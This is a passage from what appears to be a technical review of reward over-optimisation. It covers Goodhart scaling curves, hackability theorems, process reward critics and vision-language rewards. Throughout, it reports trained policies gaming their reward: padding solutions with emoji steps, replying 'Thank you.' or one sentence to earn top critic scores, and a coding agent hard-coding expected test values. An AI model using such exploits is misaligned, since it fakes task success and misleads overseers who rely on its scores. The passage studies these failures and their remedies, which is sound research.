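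For the coding agent, one such boundary is the limit of forty steps. While it has steps to spare, the agent can do more debugging and run more of the checks that raise the reviewer's score. Once it uses all forty, each extra check replaces a debugging step.

Karwowski and colleagues looked for this drop in small artificial environments, such as grids and random decision problems, using proxies that differed from the true reward by varying amounts. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Drops were more likely when the proxy differed more from the true reward and optimisation was stronger. The percentage depends on how they generated the rewards, so it is not an estimate of how often language models will over-optimise.

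### The curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

In 2022, Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements of the rise and fall in language models. In place of human raters, they used a model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It compared 100,000 pairs of responses and always marked the one it scored higher as better. They trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons and kept the remaining 10% as a test set.

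They set the starting policy's average gold score to zero and measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence. Two formulas fitted the gold score, R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Best-of-n samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The constants α and β differ between the two methods. A larger α increases the initial gain, and a larger β makes the gain erode sooner.

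Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so

peak at d = α ÷ 2β, with R = α² ÷ 4β

and the gain has vanished at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. Setting this to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so

peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), with R = βd

and the gain vanishes at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are invented values. Best-of-n then peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes at about 147 samples. The gain disappears at d = 4, which would take about 24 million samples. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the starting policy because each update builds on the one before.

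Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trial and error, and the one for reinforcement learning cannot hold near the start, where its slope is infinite. But they proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so their gains lasted longer. Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to extremal Goodhart, which occurs when the policy leaves the range of the proxy's training data. They link regressional Goodhart to the gap between α and the slope of the proxy score. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

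A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This does not suggest that larger policies over-optimise sooner, but it is weak evidence because it covers only two sizes, both small by current standards.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that adjust a policy directly on human comparisons. The formula for the reinforcement learning curves also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

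Aouad and colleagues added the amount of training data. In their law, performance grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training may use. Constant factors aside, more KL stops helping once K exceeds log M, and doubling the useful amount means squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 100,000 to 10 billion. The law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. This expression levels off instead of falling, because it describes how much performance the data can support, not how far a badly managed run will drop.

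### Is the drift inevitable?

These results invite the conclusion that any learned reward will fail if training pushes on it hard enough. Step by step, the argument is:

1. A learned reviewer is imperfect, so there are two policies for which it gives the worse one the higher score.
2. Training keeps raising the reviewer's average score.
3. If training goes on long enough, it will move from a better policy to a worse one that the reviewer scores higher.
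4. The grounded objective will therefore fall in the end.

A theorem supports the claim that such a pair of policies exists. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. Switching from π to π′ then raises one return and lowers the other. If no such policies exist, the pair of rewards is unhackable. This is always so if one reward is the same for every policy, or if the two rewards rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues proved that there are no other unhackable pairs when the set of possible policies contains some policy together with every policy sufficiently close to it.

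Geometrically, two rewards that rank policies differently point in different directions, so some small step raises one reward and lowers the other. A policy in the interior of the solid can take that step because it can move a little in any direction.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth a true reward of 1. The proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot makes a fixed choice of rooms, switching to a choice with a higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward. This no longer holds if the robot can choose at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom half the time has an expected true reward of 1.5 and an expected proxy reward of 0.5. Switching to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy reward to 1 and lowers the true reward to 1.

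Even if a bad move is possible, training may not lead to it. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. Their definition also counts pairs of policies that hardly matter, because the better policy has a low proxy score and is too complex for training to find. For example, they note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

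The theorem also does not hold for restricted sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any true reward and any finite set of policies, some useful unhackable proxy exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later corrected a condition of this result, requiring that the points representing the policies do not all lie on one line. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a set of two policies, the starting one and the optimised one. Its proxy is unhackable on that set because, under the paper's assumptions, the optimised policy cannot be worse than the starting one.

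The theorem does not apply directly to neural networks. A language model has infinitely many possible settings but far fewer parameters than situations it could encounter, so its possible policies do not contain a full neighbourhood in the space of all policies. Skalse and colleagues give two examples of infinite policy sets without full neighbourhoods, one that allows an unhackable pair and one that does not. Even where an unhackable proxy exists, the company has no assurance that its reviewer is one.

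Developers can also stop training before the bad move. Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for someone who knows that the directions of the proxy and the true reward are at most an angle θ apart. In their idealised form of training, the rule is to stop when

proxy gain per unit of movement < sin θ × initial rate of gain

With θ = 30°, training stops once the proxy is rising at less than half its initial rate, because some true reward within 30° of the proxy could then start to fall. This rule prevented a drop in the true reward in every experiment. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops training when any true reward within the angle could fall, even though most would have kept rising. If the developer's estimate of θ is too low, the rule no longer guarantees that the true reward won't fall.

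Some imperfections do no harm. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a constant offset, which leaves every ranking unchanged. This offset is always undetermined in reward models that learn from human comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that comparisons reveal only the differences between rewards, so adding the same amount to all of them fits the data equally well. The argument for inevitable drift therefore has to assume that the reviewer ranks policies wrongly, not just that its scores are inaccurate.

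Even when the learned signal ranks outputs wrongly, the true reward does not always rise and then fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls its main theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but the theorem shows only that the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once as best-of-n or a similar method selects more strongly. The average true reward can therefore rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily.

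There can be more than four. Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded true reward, but it needs a further condition, because the true reward can rise and fall repeatedly as the proxy score increases. For example, let x be the share of outputs with a lower proxy score, and let the true reward be 1 + sin(log(−log x)). The average true reward under best-of-n then keeps rising and falling forever as n grows.

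Wahi calculated exact curves for two imperfect scorers and a policy with five possible outputs, whose average true reward starts at 0.31. One scorer gives its top score to a nearly worthless output that the policy produces once in 200 attempts. With that scorer, best-of-n raises the average true reward to 0.68 at n = 8, but the average falls to 0.29 by n = 100 and approaches 0.10 as n grows further. The other scorer gives its top score to a worthless output that already makes up half of what the policy produces, and the true reward falls from the start. The proxy score rises throughout in both cases, so telling them apart requires measuring the true reward separately.

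## Models that score each reasoning step

Researchers have studied process critics, such as the coding agent's reviewer, mainly on mathematics problems, where the steps are lines of reasoning and a program can check the final answer against the correct one. This check measures the true reward separately from the critic, so researchers can see when the critic's score diverges from it.

### Where the step labels come from

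A critic learns from solutions in which every step has a label. In early work, people supplied the labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) cites PRM800K, a dataset in which human annotators judged individual steps of mathematical solutions. Such labels are accurate, but *MM-PRM* (2025) notes that they are slow and expensive to produce, especially when the work needs experts.

A cheaper method is to cut a solution off after a given step, have a language model finish it several times, and check how many of the continuations reach the correct answer. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, sampled eight continuations from each step and labelled the step correct if any of them succeeded. Under this rule, a step from which only 10% of continuations succeed still has a 57% chance of being labelled correct. A wrong step can be labelled correct because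 the model later fixes the mistake or guesses the answer, and a correct step can be labelled wrong because the rest of the problem is too hard for the model.

In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) ran an agent repeatedly on the same tasks and labelled each action with the average result of all the attempts that took that action in the same situation. If only one attempt did so, the label was that attempt's result, however good or bad the action was.

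### What a step's score means

Some critics estimate the chance that an attempt will succeed, while others estimate whether the solution is free of errors so far. The two can give very different scores to a step that does nothing. Suppose a policy solves 3% of a set of problems and opens every solution by promising to work carefully. The promise contains no error, so an error-finding critic should score it close to 1. But it brings the policy no closer to the answer, so a critic that estimates the chance of success should score it about 0.03.

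What the scores mean also affects how developers combine them into one score for the whole solution. If the critic estimates the chance of success, the natural choice is the last step's score, because it reflects all the earlier steps. The lowest score suits an error-finding critic better, because one error is enough to spoil a solution.

*Rewarding Progress* (2024) instead rewards each step by how much it changes the chance of success, so the promise to work carefully would earn nothing.

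### The case for scoring steps

An outcome reward treats every step of a solution alike, whether or not the step is correct. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) measured how often steps were correct in 1,000 solutions by the language model Qwen3-8B. An outcome reward would have encouraged the 18.2% of steps that were wrong in solutions with the right answer, and discouraged the 49.9% of steps that were correct in solutions with the wrong answer.

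Critics have worked well in search, where they choose among finished solutions. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), critics trained on step labels picked a correct solution from 500 candidates more often than critics trained on outcomes, whatever the amount of training data. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) had a critic choose among 1,024 answers from a 7-billion-parameter model to each problem in MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. A single answer was right 42.4% of the time, the most common answer 57.4%, and the critic's choice 62.6%.

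Critics can also speed up learning. *Rewarding Progress* found that reinforcement learning was six times as sample-efficient with its critics as with outcome-trained reward models, and accuracy was 7% higher. With a critic, Cheng and colleagues reached the same accuracy on MATH problems in about 30% of the training steps they needed when they rewarded only correct final answers.

Choudhury's agent did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based game, using commands such as going to a shelf or picking up a mug. Over three rounds of training on a critic's scores, the agent's success rate on unfamiliar games rose from 64.9% to 88.1%. Before each round, Choudhury retrained the critic on attempts by the latest version of the agent, so the critic's training data was similar to the behaviour it scored.

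### A policy trained only on the critic's score

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) removed the outcome reward and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, using GRPO with a critic's score as the only reward. They trained it on the 2024 problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, and tracked accuracy separately.

In one run, the critic was Skywork-1.5B, which estimates the chance of success. The average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. In the other run, the critic was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which identifies the first error, and each solution's reward was its lowest step score. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to answer every problem with only one sentence, which said it would solve the problem step by step and so contained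 no error for the critic to detect.

The policy trained on Skywork's scores wrote elaborate mathematics, so its reward might have come from better reasoning that still didn't reach the correct answer. To test this, Tiwari and colleagues reworded its solutions to the 2025 AIME problems without changing the mathematics. If the critic's scores depended only on the reasoning, they should have stayed the same.

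| Solutions scored by Skywork-1.5B | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 (43%) of that gain. Tiwari and colleagues attribute that 43% to style. Rewording ordinary solutions lowered a larger Skywork critic's scores by only 0.02 on average, which suggests that rewording alone doesn't explain the 0.169 drop, although the smaller critic might be more sensitive to rewording.

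The other 57% of the gain may not come from better reasoning. Rewording a solution largely preserves its layout and choice of methods, and the policy may have learned to use the layouts and methods that the critic scores highly. Since accuracy on the training problems stayed close to zero, more than 43% of the gain may well be unrelated to correctness.

The experiment provides less evidence about stronger policies. A model that can solve almost none of the problems faces a cold start, so an outcome reward would also have taught it little. One year of AIME has only 30 problems, so the policy could adapt to the critic's scores on a few prompts. Most developers would also include an outcome reward when answers are available, as they are for AIME.

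Cheng and colleagues got much better results with a stronger policy and easier problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems, again with only a critic's score, and its average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 39.5% to 49.3%. But the 49.3% comes from the best version saved during training, and the critic's score alone would not have been enough to identify that version.

Tiwari and colleagues also altered existing solutions to see how critics' scores changed, without training a policy. Their results are inconsistent for one alteration, which paired a solution with an unrelated question. In the text, they write that Skywork's 7-billion-parameter critic reliably penalised the mismatch, typically lowering the score by about 0.8, while Qwen's critic largely missed it. But their summary table gives average drops of 0.20 for Skywork and 0.32 for Qwen. Given the spread in the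 table, drops of 0.8 could not have been typical for Skywork, so this test does not support a ranking of the two critics.

They conclude that current critics are "fluency detectors" rather than checkers of reasoning. In the same table, changing the numbers in a question so that the solution no longer matched lowered the score from Qwen's critic by 0.85 on average, which suggests that the conclusion is too strong for that critic. Removing the question lowered the score by only 0.07. A critic can check the arithmetic in a solution without seeing the question, but it cannot tell whether the solution answers the question.

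### Why sums reward padding

A critic's scores can mislead a policy even when each one is reasonable, depending on how the training program combines them. Suppose a coat costs $40, and a shop takes off 25% and then another 10% of the reduced price. A correct solution has two steps, 40 × 0.75 = 30 and 30 × 0.9 = 27. A wrong solution adds the discounts to get 35% and calculates 40 × 0.65 = 26. With invented scores from an error-finding critic, the totals might be:

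| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90, 0.90 | 1.80 | 0.90 |
| Wrong | 0.20, 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Wrong, after restating the question six times | 0.95 six times, 0.20, 0.30 | 6.20 | 0.20 |
| Opening remark only | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The critic has identified the errors, but summing the step scores still favours the padded wrong solution, because every harmless extra step adds to the total. Using the minimum score instead removes the benefit of padding and puts the correct solution well above both wrong ones. But it ranks the opening remark highest, because a response that doesn't attempt the problem has no weak step.

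Gao, Xu and colleagues observed the padding failure in training. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers plus the sum of a critic's step scores. With the reward for correct answers alone, accuracy on MATH rose from 24.90% to 30.58%. With the critic's scores added, accuracy fell to 11.16% after one pass through the data and was lower still after later passes. The policy had learned to add steps containing a single word or an emoji after solving the problem.

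In one published example, the critic scored the real steps above 0.9 and the meaningless ones between 0.12 and 0.20. The meaningless steps correctly received low scores, but any positive score still increased the sum, and the solution's return reached 146.42. A correct answer added 5 to the return, the same as 25 meaningless steps at 0.20 each.

They tested two repairs, both of which limit what extra steps can earn. One, called Clip, subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero. Good steps then earn nothing and bad steps cost something, so padding cannot raise the total. The other, called Delta, gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. For three steps with scores a, b and c, followed by a final step that earns nothing, the rewards add up to

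(a − b) + (b − c) + c = a

However many steps the policy adds, the critic's contribution to the whole solution is only the first step's score.

With both repairs, training no longer collapsed and accuracy reached 31.44%, but the critic added less than one percentage point to the accuracy achieved by rewarding correct answers alone. The gain was slightly larger, from 27.05% to 28.20%, when the policy sampled its answers at random instead of always choosing the most probable next token.

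*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which policies repeat early steps that are known to earn partial credit. Its remedy is to subtract 0.3 when a solution keeps repeating steps without reaching the exact answer. This works only if the critic recognises the repetition.

### Taking the minimum, and what it misses

Cheng and colleagues built their method, PURE, around the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, because the earlier steps led to it. Later steps get zero. In practice they use a smooth version, which multiplies each step's score r by a weight proportional to

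exp(−r ÷ T)

where T is a small constant. They set T to 0.1, so if a solution's two steps score 0.9 and 0.2, the weaker step has about 99.9% of the weight.

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the sum of the step scores instead, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average accuracy had fallen to about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. One example from the paper suggests why. The critic gave high scores to the opening steps, in which the model thought about the problem, and low scores to the steps in which it tried to solve the problem and went wrong. Summing these scores trained the policy to think more and attempt solutions less.

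With the minimum, training remained stable for more than 200 steps. At about step 270, the critic's reward rose sharply while accuracy dropped. The policy had begun to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. Cheng and colleagues explain that the critic processes text from left to right and scores each step without information about whether anything follows, so it scores a polite phrase as if it were the harmless start of a solution. They saw this failure in every run that used only the critic's score.

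Other details of the calculation can favour very short solutions. In one version, Cheng and colleagues subtracted a baseline for every step, which penalised solutions with more steps even when their total scores were equal. The policy learned to put everything into one step, leaving no separate steps to score. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports empty, nonsensical and single-step outputs from policies trained on two kinds of critic. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists both needless extra steps and extremely few steps among the ways policies exploit critics.

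Cheng and colleagues avoided the empty replies by adding a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems. Average accuracy then reached 53.3%, compared with 48.3% for a policy trained on correct answers to all the problems. Almost all of that difference comes from AMC23, a benchmark with 40 problems. On the other four benchmarks, the averages are 46.0% and 45.3%. Two other base models gained about 3.5 points on those four, which is better evidence that combining the two rewards helps.

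### Tying the steps to the final answer

Another approach derives each step's reward from the probability that the whole solution is correct. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, call theirs conditional reward modelling. Their critic estimates h(t), the probability that step t is the one where the solution goes wrong, given that every earlier step was sound. The probability that a solution with T steps contains no such error is

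S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

and the reward for each step is

r(t) = log(1 − h(t))

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the rewards for all the steps add up to log S(T). Here padding can't raise the sum, because no reward can be above zero. If each step of the correct coat solution has an h of 0.1, the total is log 0.81, or about −0.21. If the wrong solution's first step has an h of 0.8, that step alone lowers the total by 1.61. Six restatements of the question at 0.01 each would lower the total by another 0.06.

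When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an ordinary process critic, the reward rose while the model produced long, repetitive text and its accuracy fell. Training stayed stable with conditional rewards, and accuracy averaged 48.5% over six benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for the ordinary critic and 43.7% for rewards based on correct final answers. Combining the conditional and final-answer rewards raised the average to 49.7%. Some of these benchmarks are small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and adding final-answer rewards lowered accuracy on it from 43.3% to 33.3%, a difference of three problems.

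Zhang and colleagues also trained the conditional critic on data from VersaPRM, a project that extends step scoring beyond mathematics. In five other subjects, including biology and history, it usually beat the alternatives at choosing among finished answers. The policy did not need correct answers during reinforcement learning, but training the critic did require them, because its training data recorded which solutions had ended correctly.

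The formula still rewards saying nothing. An opening remark with an h of 0.01 has a total of −0.01, better than the correct solution's −0.21. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, S(t) is the chance that nothing has gone wrong by step t, although they describe it as the chance of eventually reaching the correct answer. The two are equal only when the solution is finished. To penalise an early stop, the critic has to detect that the solution has ended without an answer. The stable runs suggest that the critic could do this, or that training never pushed the policy far enough to exploit the flaw.

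### When the steps are actions

The coding agent's steps change files and run commands, so it resembles Choudhury's household agent more than it resembles a policy that writes mathematics. Choudhury's critic estimated the chance of eventual success, which should make it less vulnerable to empty remarks than a critic that looks for errors, but the policy still over-optimised it.

In a run with a critic trained on 10,000 attempts, the agent's success rate peaked at 82% and then fell to 70% after about 400 training steps. The critic's average score on separate validation data kept rising throughout. Choudhury names two likely causes of such failures. The policy may move too far from the behaviour the critic learned from, or the critic may have learned from too few attempts. This experiment studied the second cause and limited how far the policy moved.

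Choudhury also tried to detect the problem without measuring the success rate, by having several critics, each trained on a different part of the data, score the same policy. If the critics had made different mistakes, their scores should have diverged as the policy began to exploit one critic's mistakes. But all the scores rose together. The critics probably shared the same mistakes, since they had learned from the same agent's attempts at the same kinds of task. A company that monitored several such reviewers would see their scores rise steadily while its agent fixed fewer bugs.

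### Are process critics needed?

DeepSeek did not use process critics in its reasoning model R1, for reasons described in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also found that a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and that retraining the critic takes extra work. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a similar problem with a learned helpfulness reward, where the policy could earn high scores while getting worse at complex reasoning.

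The first two reasons are weaker for school mathematics, where solutions usually divide into clear steps, than for open-ended work such as planning or debugging. The evidence on hacking mostly supports DeepSeek where the critic's score is the only reward, though Zhang and colleagues' stable runs are an exception. "Inevitably" is too strong where the critic supplements a reward for correct answers. Cheng and colleagues' standard mixed run, which used the minimum, stayed stable, as did the runs of Gao, Xu and colleagues after the repairs. But mixed training can still collapse. Cheng and colleagues' did so at step 25 when they summed the critic's scores, and at step 365 when they used the minimum but doubled the critic's rewards. Retraining the critic takes extra resources, but some developers accept this. For example, PRIME, another training method, updates its critic throughout training.

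Another argument is that outcome rewards already contain some information about steps. In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, Sullivan and Koller (2025) proved that GRPO with outcome rewards is equivalent to a method that scores steps, if attempts in the same group begin with the same text. Suppose the coding agent makes four attempts at a bug. Two begin by opening file A, and one of them passes the tests. The other two begin by opening file B, and both fail. As in the earlier GRPO example, a quarter of the attempts succeed, so the success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58.

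The step of opening file A is part of one success and one failure, so its average push is

(1.73 − 0.58) ÷ 2 = +0.58

This step would have had the same advantage if a critic had scored it 0.5, the success rate of the attempts that began with it. Opening file B gets an advantage of −0.58. Training therefore encourages the first step and discourages opening file B, although nobody scored either one. These implicit scores are averages of real test results, so the policy cannot raise them without also raising the outcome reward.

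The proof assumes that every token counts equally in the update and that the program makes only one update from each batch. Sullivan and Koller also checked how often attempts share an opening. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with six attempts per problem, 99.8% of the groups contained some shared text. That figure may exaggerate the overlap, because a single shared token is enough to count. They found that the overlap grew considerably during training as the policy's outputs became more alike.

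The implicit scores can also make an excellent attempt less likely. If it shares its opening with several bad attempts, training discourages that opening. Sullivan and Koller give an example with six attempts. The best one earns 1, two others with the same opening earn 0, and the remaining three earn 0.5. The shared opening has an advantage of −0.22, which counts three times because three attempts contain it. Their correction divides each token's contribution by the number of attempts that share it. It beat standard GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons on two small models, although many of the differences were within the margin of error.

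The proof weakens the claim that outcome rewards cannot tell steps apart, but it does not make learned critics redundant. Once two attempts differ by even one token, each later step is scored only by the result of its own attempt. Attempts by the coding agent that run to forty steps are likely to diverge early. The implicit scores also don't help with the cold start, where a learned critic can.

### Right answers from unsound reasoning

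The strongest argument for judging the process is that a correct answer is itself an imperfect signal. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied a 4-billion-parameter model trained only on whether its final answers were correct. In one problem, the model had to find every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. After two failed attempts, it wrote down the correct pair without deriving it. It checked the pair for n = 1, wrote that it worked for every n, and made another mistake that did not affect the answer. A reward based only on the final answer gives this solution full marks because the pair is correct.

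Mang and colleagues call such unexplained jumps Miracle Steps, and found five other kinds of unsound solution, such as dividing by a quantity that might be zero. To see whether the model could reach answers without reasoning, they had it give only a final answer and looked at its 64 most likely answers. For problems where it had produced Miracle Steps, the correct answer was among those 64 83% of the time, compared with 63% for problems with other unsound solutions. This suggests that the model sometimes recalls an answer from its earlier training, though they acknowledge that the link is only a correlation.

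Stronger models from 2025 had the same problem. On 32 questions, 14% of GPT-5's correct answers and 48% of o4-mini's had unsound reasoning. Mang and colleagues chose questions on which their own model's correct answers all had unsound reasoning, so these figures do not show how often the problem occurs on ordinary questions.

Mang and colleagues then replaced the outcome reward with a learned model that scores a whole solution from 0 to 10 against a list of criteria for that problem. The number of Miracle Steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. The share of AIME 2024 problems with at least one sound, correct solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Minor errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which they attribute to longer and more detailed solutions.

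Gemini 2.5 Pro judged which solutions were sound, but it had also written the criteria and supplied the scores used to train the reward model. The policy may therefore have partly learned to produce solutions that Gemini rates highly. Human annotators mostly agreed with Gemini's judgments and found no bias towards the new policy. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, even a low rate of mistaken approvals could make a problem count as solved, so the reduction in Miracle Steps is more convincing than the rise to 62.6%.

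These results support judging how a policy reaches its answer, but they don't favour ordinary process critics. Mang and colleagues tested how well different models detected correct answers reached through unsound reasoning, using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Their model scored 0.693, and an existing process critic scored 0.381. The criteria for each problem probably helped, because they specify what a valid solution has to establish. But the scoring model stayed fixed during training, and Mang and colleagues warn it may undervalue new but valid reasoning as the policy improves.

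How much unsound reasoning matters depends on the grounded objective. If a company needs only the correct number, a recalled answer is good enough for problems the model has seen, but it will not help with new ones. If the company needs a proof, the reasoning itself must be sound. For the coding agent, the equivalent of a Miracle Step is code that passes the tests by hard-coding the expected values, without fixing the bug.

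Developers may not need a learned critic when a program can check the steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that learned critics bring back the vulnerability to gaming that automatic answer checks had removed, and proposes automatic checks for individual steps as well. Such checks cover only properties that someone can write a program to test. *LeanPRM* extends the idea to ordinary mathematical prose by training a critic on step labels from Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. These labels are more reliable than a language model's opinions, but the critic is still a learned model with errors that a policy might exploit.

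## Rewards read from learned concepts

The critics in the last section were trained to rate whether a step was sound or promising. Developers can also reward a policy for a more specific concept that a person can name, such as a true claim or a blocked threat in a board game. Such a concept reward can take little compute, and developers can tell what it is supposed to measure. But a policy can over-optimise it like any other learned signal.

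### How a concept becomes a number

When a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's activations. To build a probe, researchers collect texts with known labels, such as true and false claims, record the activations and fit a small classifier to them. The simplest kind is

score = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The score estimates the probability that the concept is present, and it can serve directly as a reward.

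A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns concepts without labels by representing activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. People can often recognise what a feature responds to. Researchers then reward the policy for activating chosen features. The reward model in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* adds many such features into one score, so developers can trace a high score to the features behind it. This may help them notice that the score depends on an irrelevant feature, but it does not stop a policy from exploiting that feature.

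Another method trains a model to turn situations and descriptions into lists of numbers, so that a situation and its correct description get similar lists. The agent gets a bonus when the list for its current situation is close to the list for "blocks an opponent's win".

### Faster learning in Connect 4

Das, Chernova and Kim (2023), in *State2Explanation*, used this matching method in Connect 4, where players drop tokens into a grid and try to get four in a row. The researchers described moves with a few concepts, such as holding the centre, making three in a row and blocking an opponent's win. They trained a model on about 3 million examples to match moves with explanations built from these concepts. While the game-playing agent learned, the system found the closest explanation for each move and looked up the bonus for that explanation's concepts.

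An agent with these bonuses needed about 200,000 fewer training samples than one without them to reach a similar win rate. The matching model chose the wrong explanation 13.9% of the time, but the agent learned about as fast as one whose bonuses came from exact rules. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the learned bonuses only equalled an existing hand-written reward. Das and colleagues had taken their concepts from that reward, so the bonuses could add little to it.

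Several choices probably kept the errors from doing harm. The concept labels came from exact rules about the board, and a move that blocks an opponent's win usually helps. The matching model was used only to determine when to give a bonus. Das and colleagues chose the size of each Connect 4 bonus by trying different values, which takes extra training runs and a reliable measure of success.

### Rewards for pictures that seem to match

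Matching an agent's situation to a concept is harder when the situation is a camera image and the concept is an instruction in ordinary language. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, can estimate whether the two match. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, gave agents extra reward when such a model rated their behaviour as similar to an instruction. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the agents earned rewards even for falling off cliffs. The models also gave high scores when recordings were played backwards or when "do not" was added to the instructions.

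Across three games, agents with these vision-language rewards scored 41% to 49% lower on average than an agent rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations. An agent with only the games' own rare rewards scored 28% lower than that same agent, so the vision-language rewards were worse than no extra reward.

Huang and colleagues tested which errors do the most damage by introducing errors into an exact reward. In one version they removed some of the correct rewards, and in the other they added small, one-off rewards at places that did not deserve them. The undeserved rewards did more damage. A missing reward slows learning, but an undeserved reward at a fixed place also gives the agent a reason to go there.

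The proposed remedy gives a single bonus only when the match exceeds a high threshold, and reduces it for instructions that seem to be fulfilled too often. Average scores rose by 67% with one reward model and 22% with another. Both averages depend heavily on large gains in one game, Minigrid. Scores in another game, Crafter, fell by 15% and 12% respectively.

Newer vision-language models make similar mistakes. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-VL to judge from videos whether a simulated robot had completed its task. When they trained the robot on a nut-assembly task with these judgements as the reward, the reward rose but the robot never succeeded.

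In another task, picking up a can and putting it in the right place, the model accepted every completed clip but also accepted 26.1% of incomplete ones. It often labelled the attempt a success as soon as the robot picked up the object. A robot can learn this step well before it learns to finish the task, and it then gains little reward by continuing.

Gumbsch and colleagues reduced these errors by rewriting the instruction before training began. A second vision-language model proposed new wordings, and the program kept a new wording if it raised

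share of incomplete clips rejected + 0.01 × share of complete clips accepted

Because accepting complete clips has a weight of only 0.01, the score depends almost entirely on avoiding false positives. An instruction that makes the model reject every clip scores 1 out of a possible 1.01, so the researchers ran the search ten times from different starting points to avoid settling on such an instruction. For the can task, the best instruction reduced false positives from 26.1% to 0%, but the model then accepted only 68.8% of complete clips.

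Those percentages are probably too favourable, because they come from the same three demonstrations the program used to choose the wording. The later training results are better evidence, since Gumbsch and colleagues measured the robot's true success separately. Across simulated tasks, the new wordings raised success rates by up to 40%. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the success rate after about 100 attempts was 20% higher than with the original instruction and similar to the rate with a hand-written success test. That result comes from three training runs.

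*VLAW* (2026) describes a simpler remedy, which is to count an attempt as successful only if the vision-language model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. This produced substantially fewer false positives than a direct yes-or-no answer, although the comparison used only 40 hand-labelled attempts. Stricter rewards also miss some real successes, which can prolong a cold start.

### Features from inside a robot's policy

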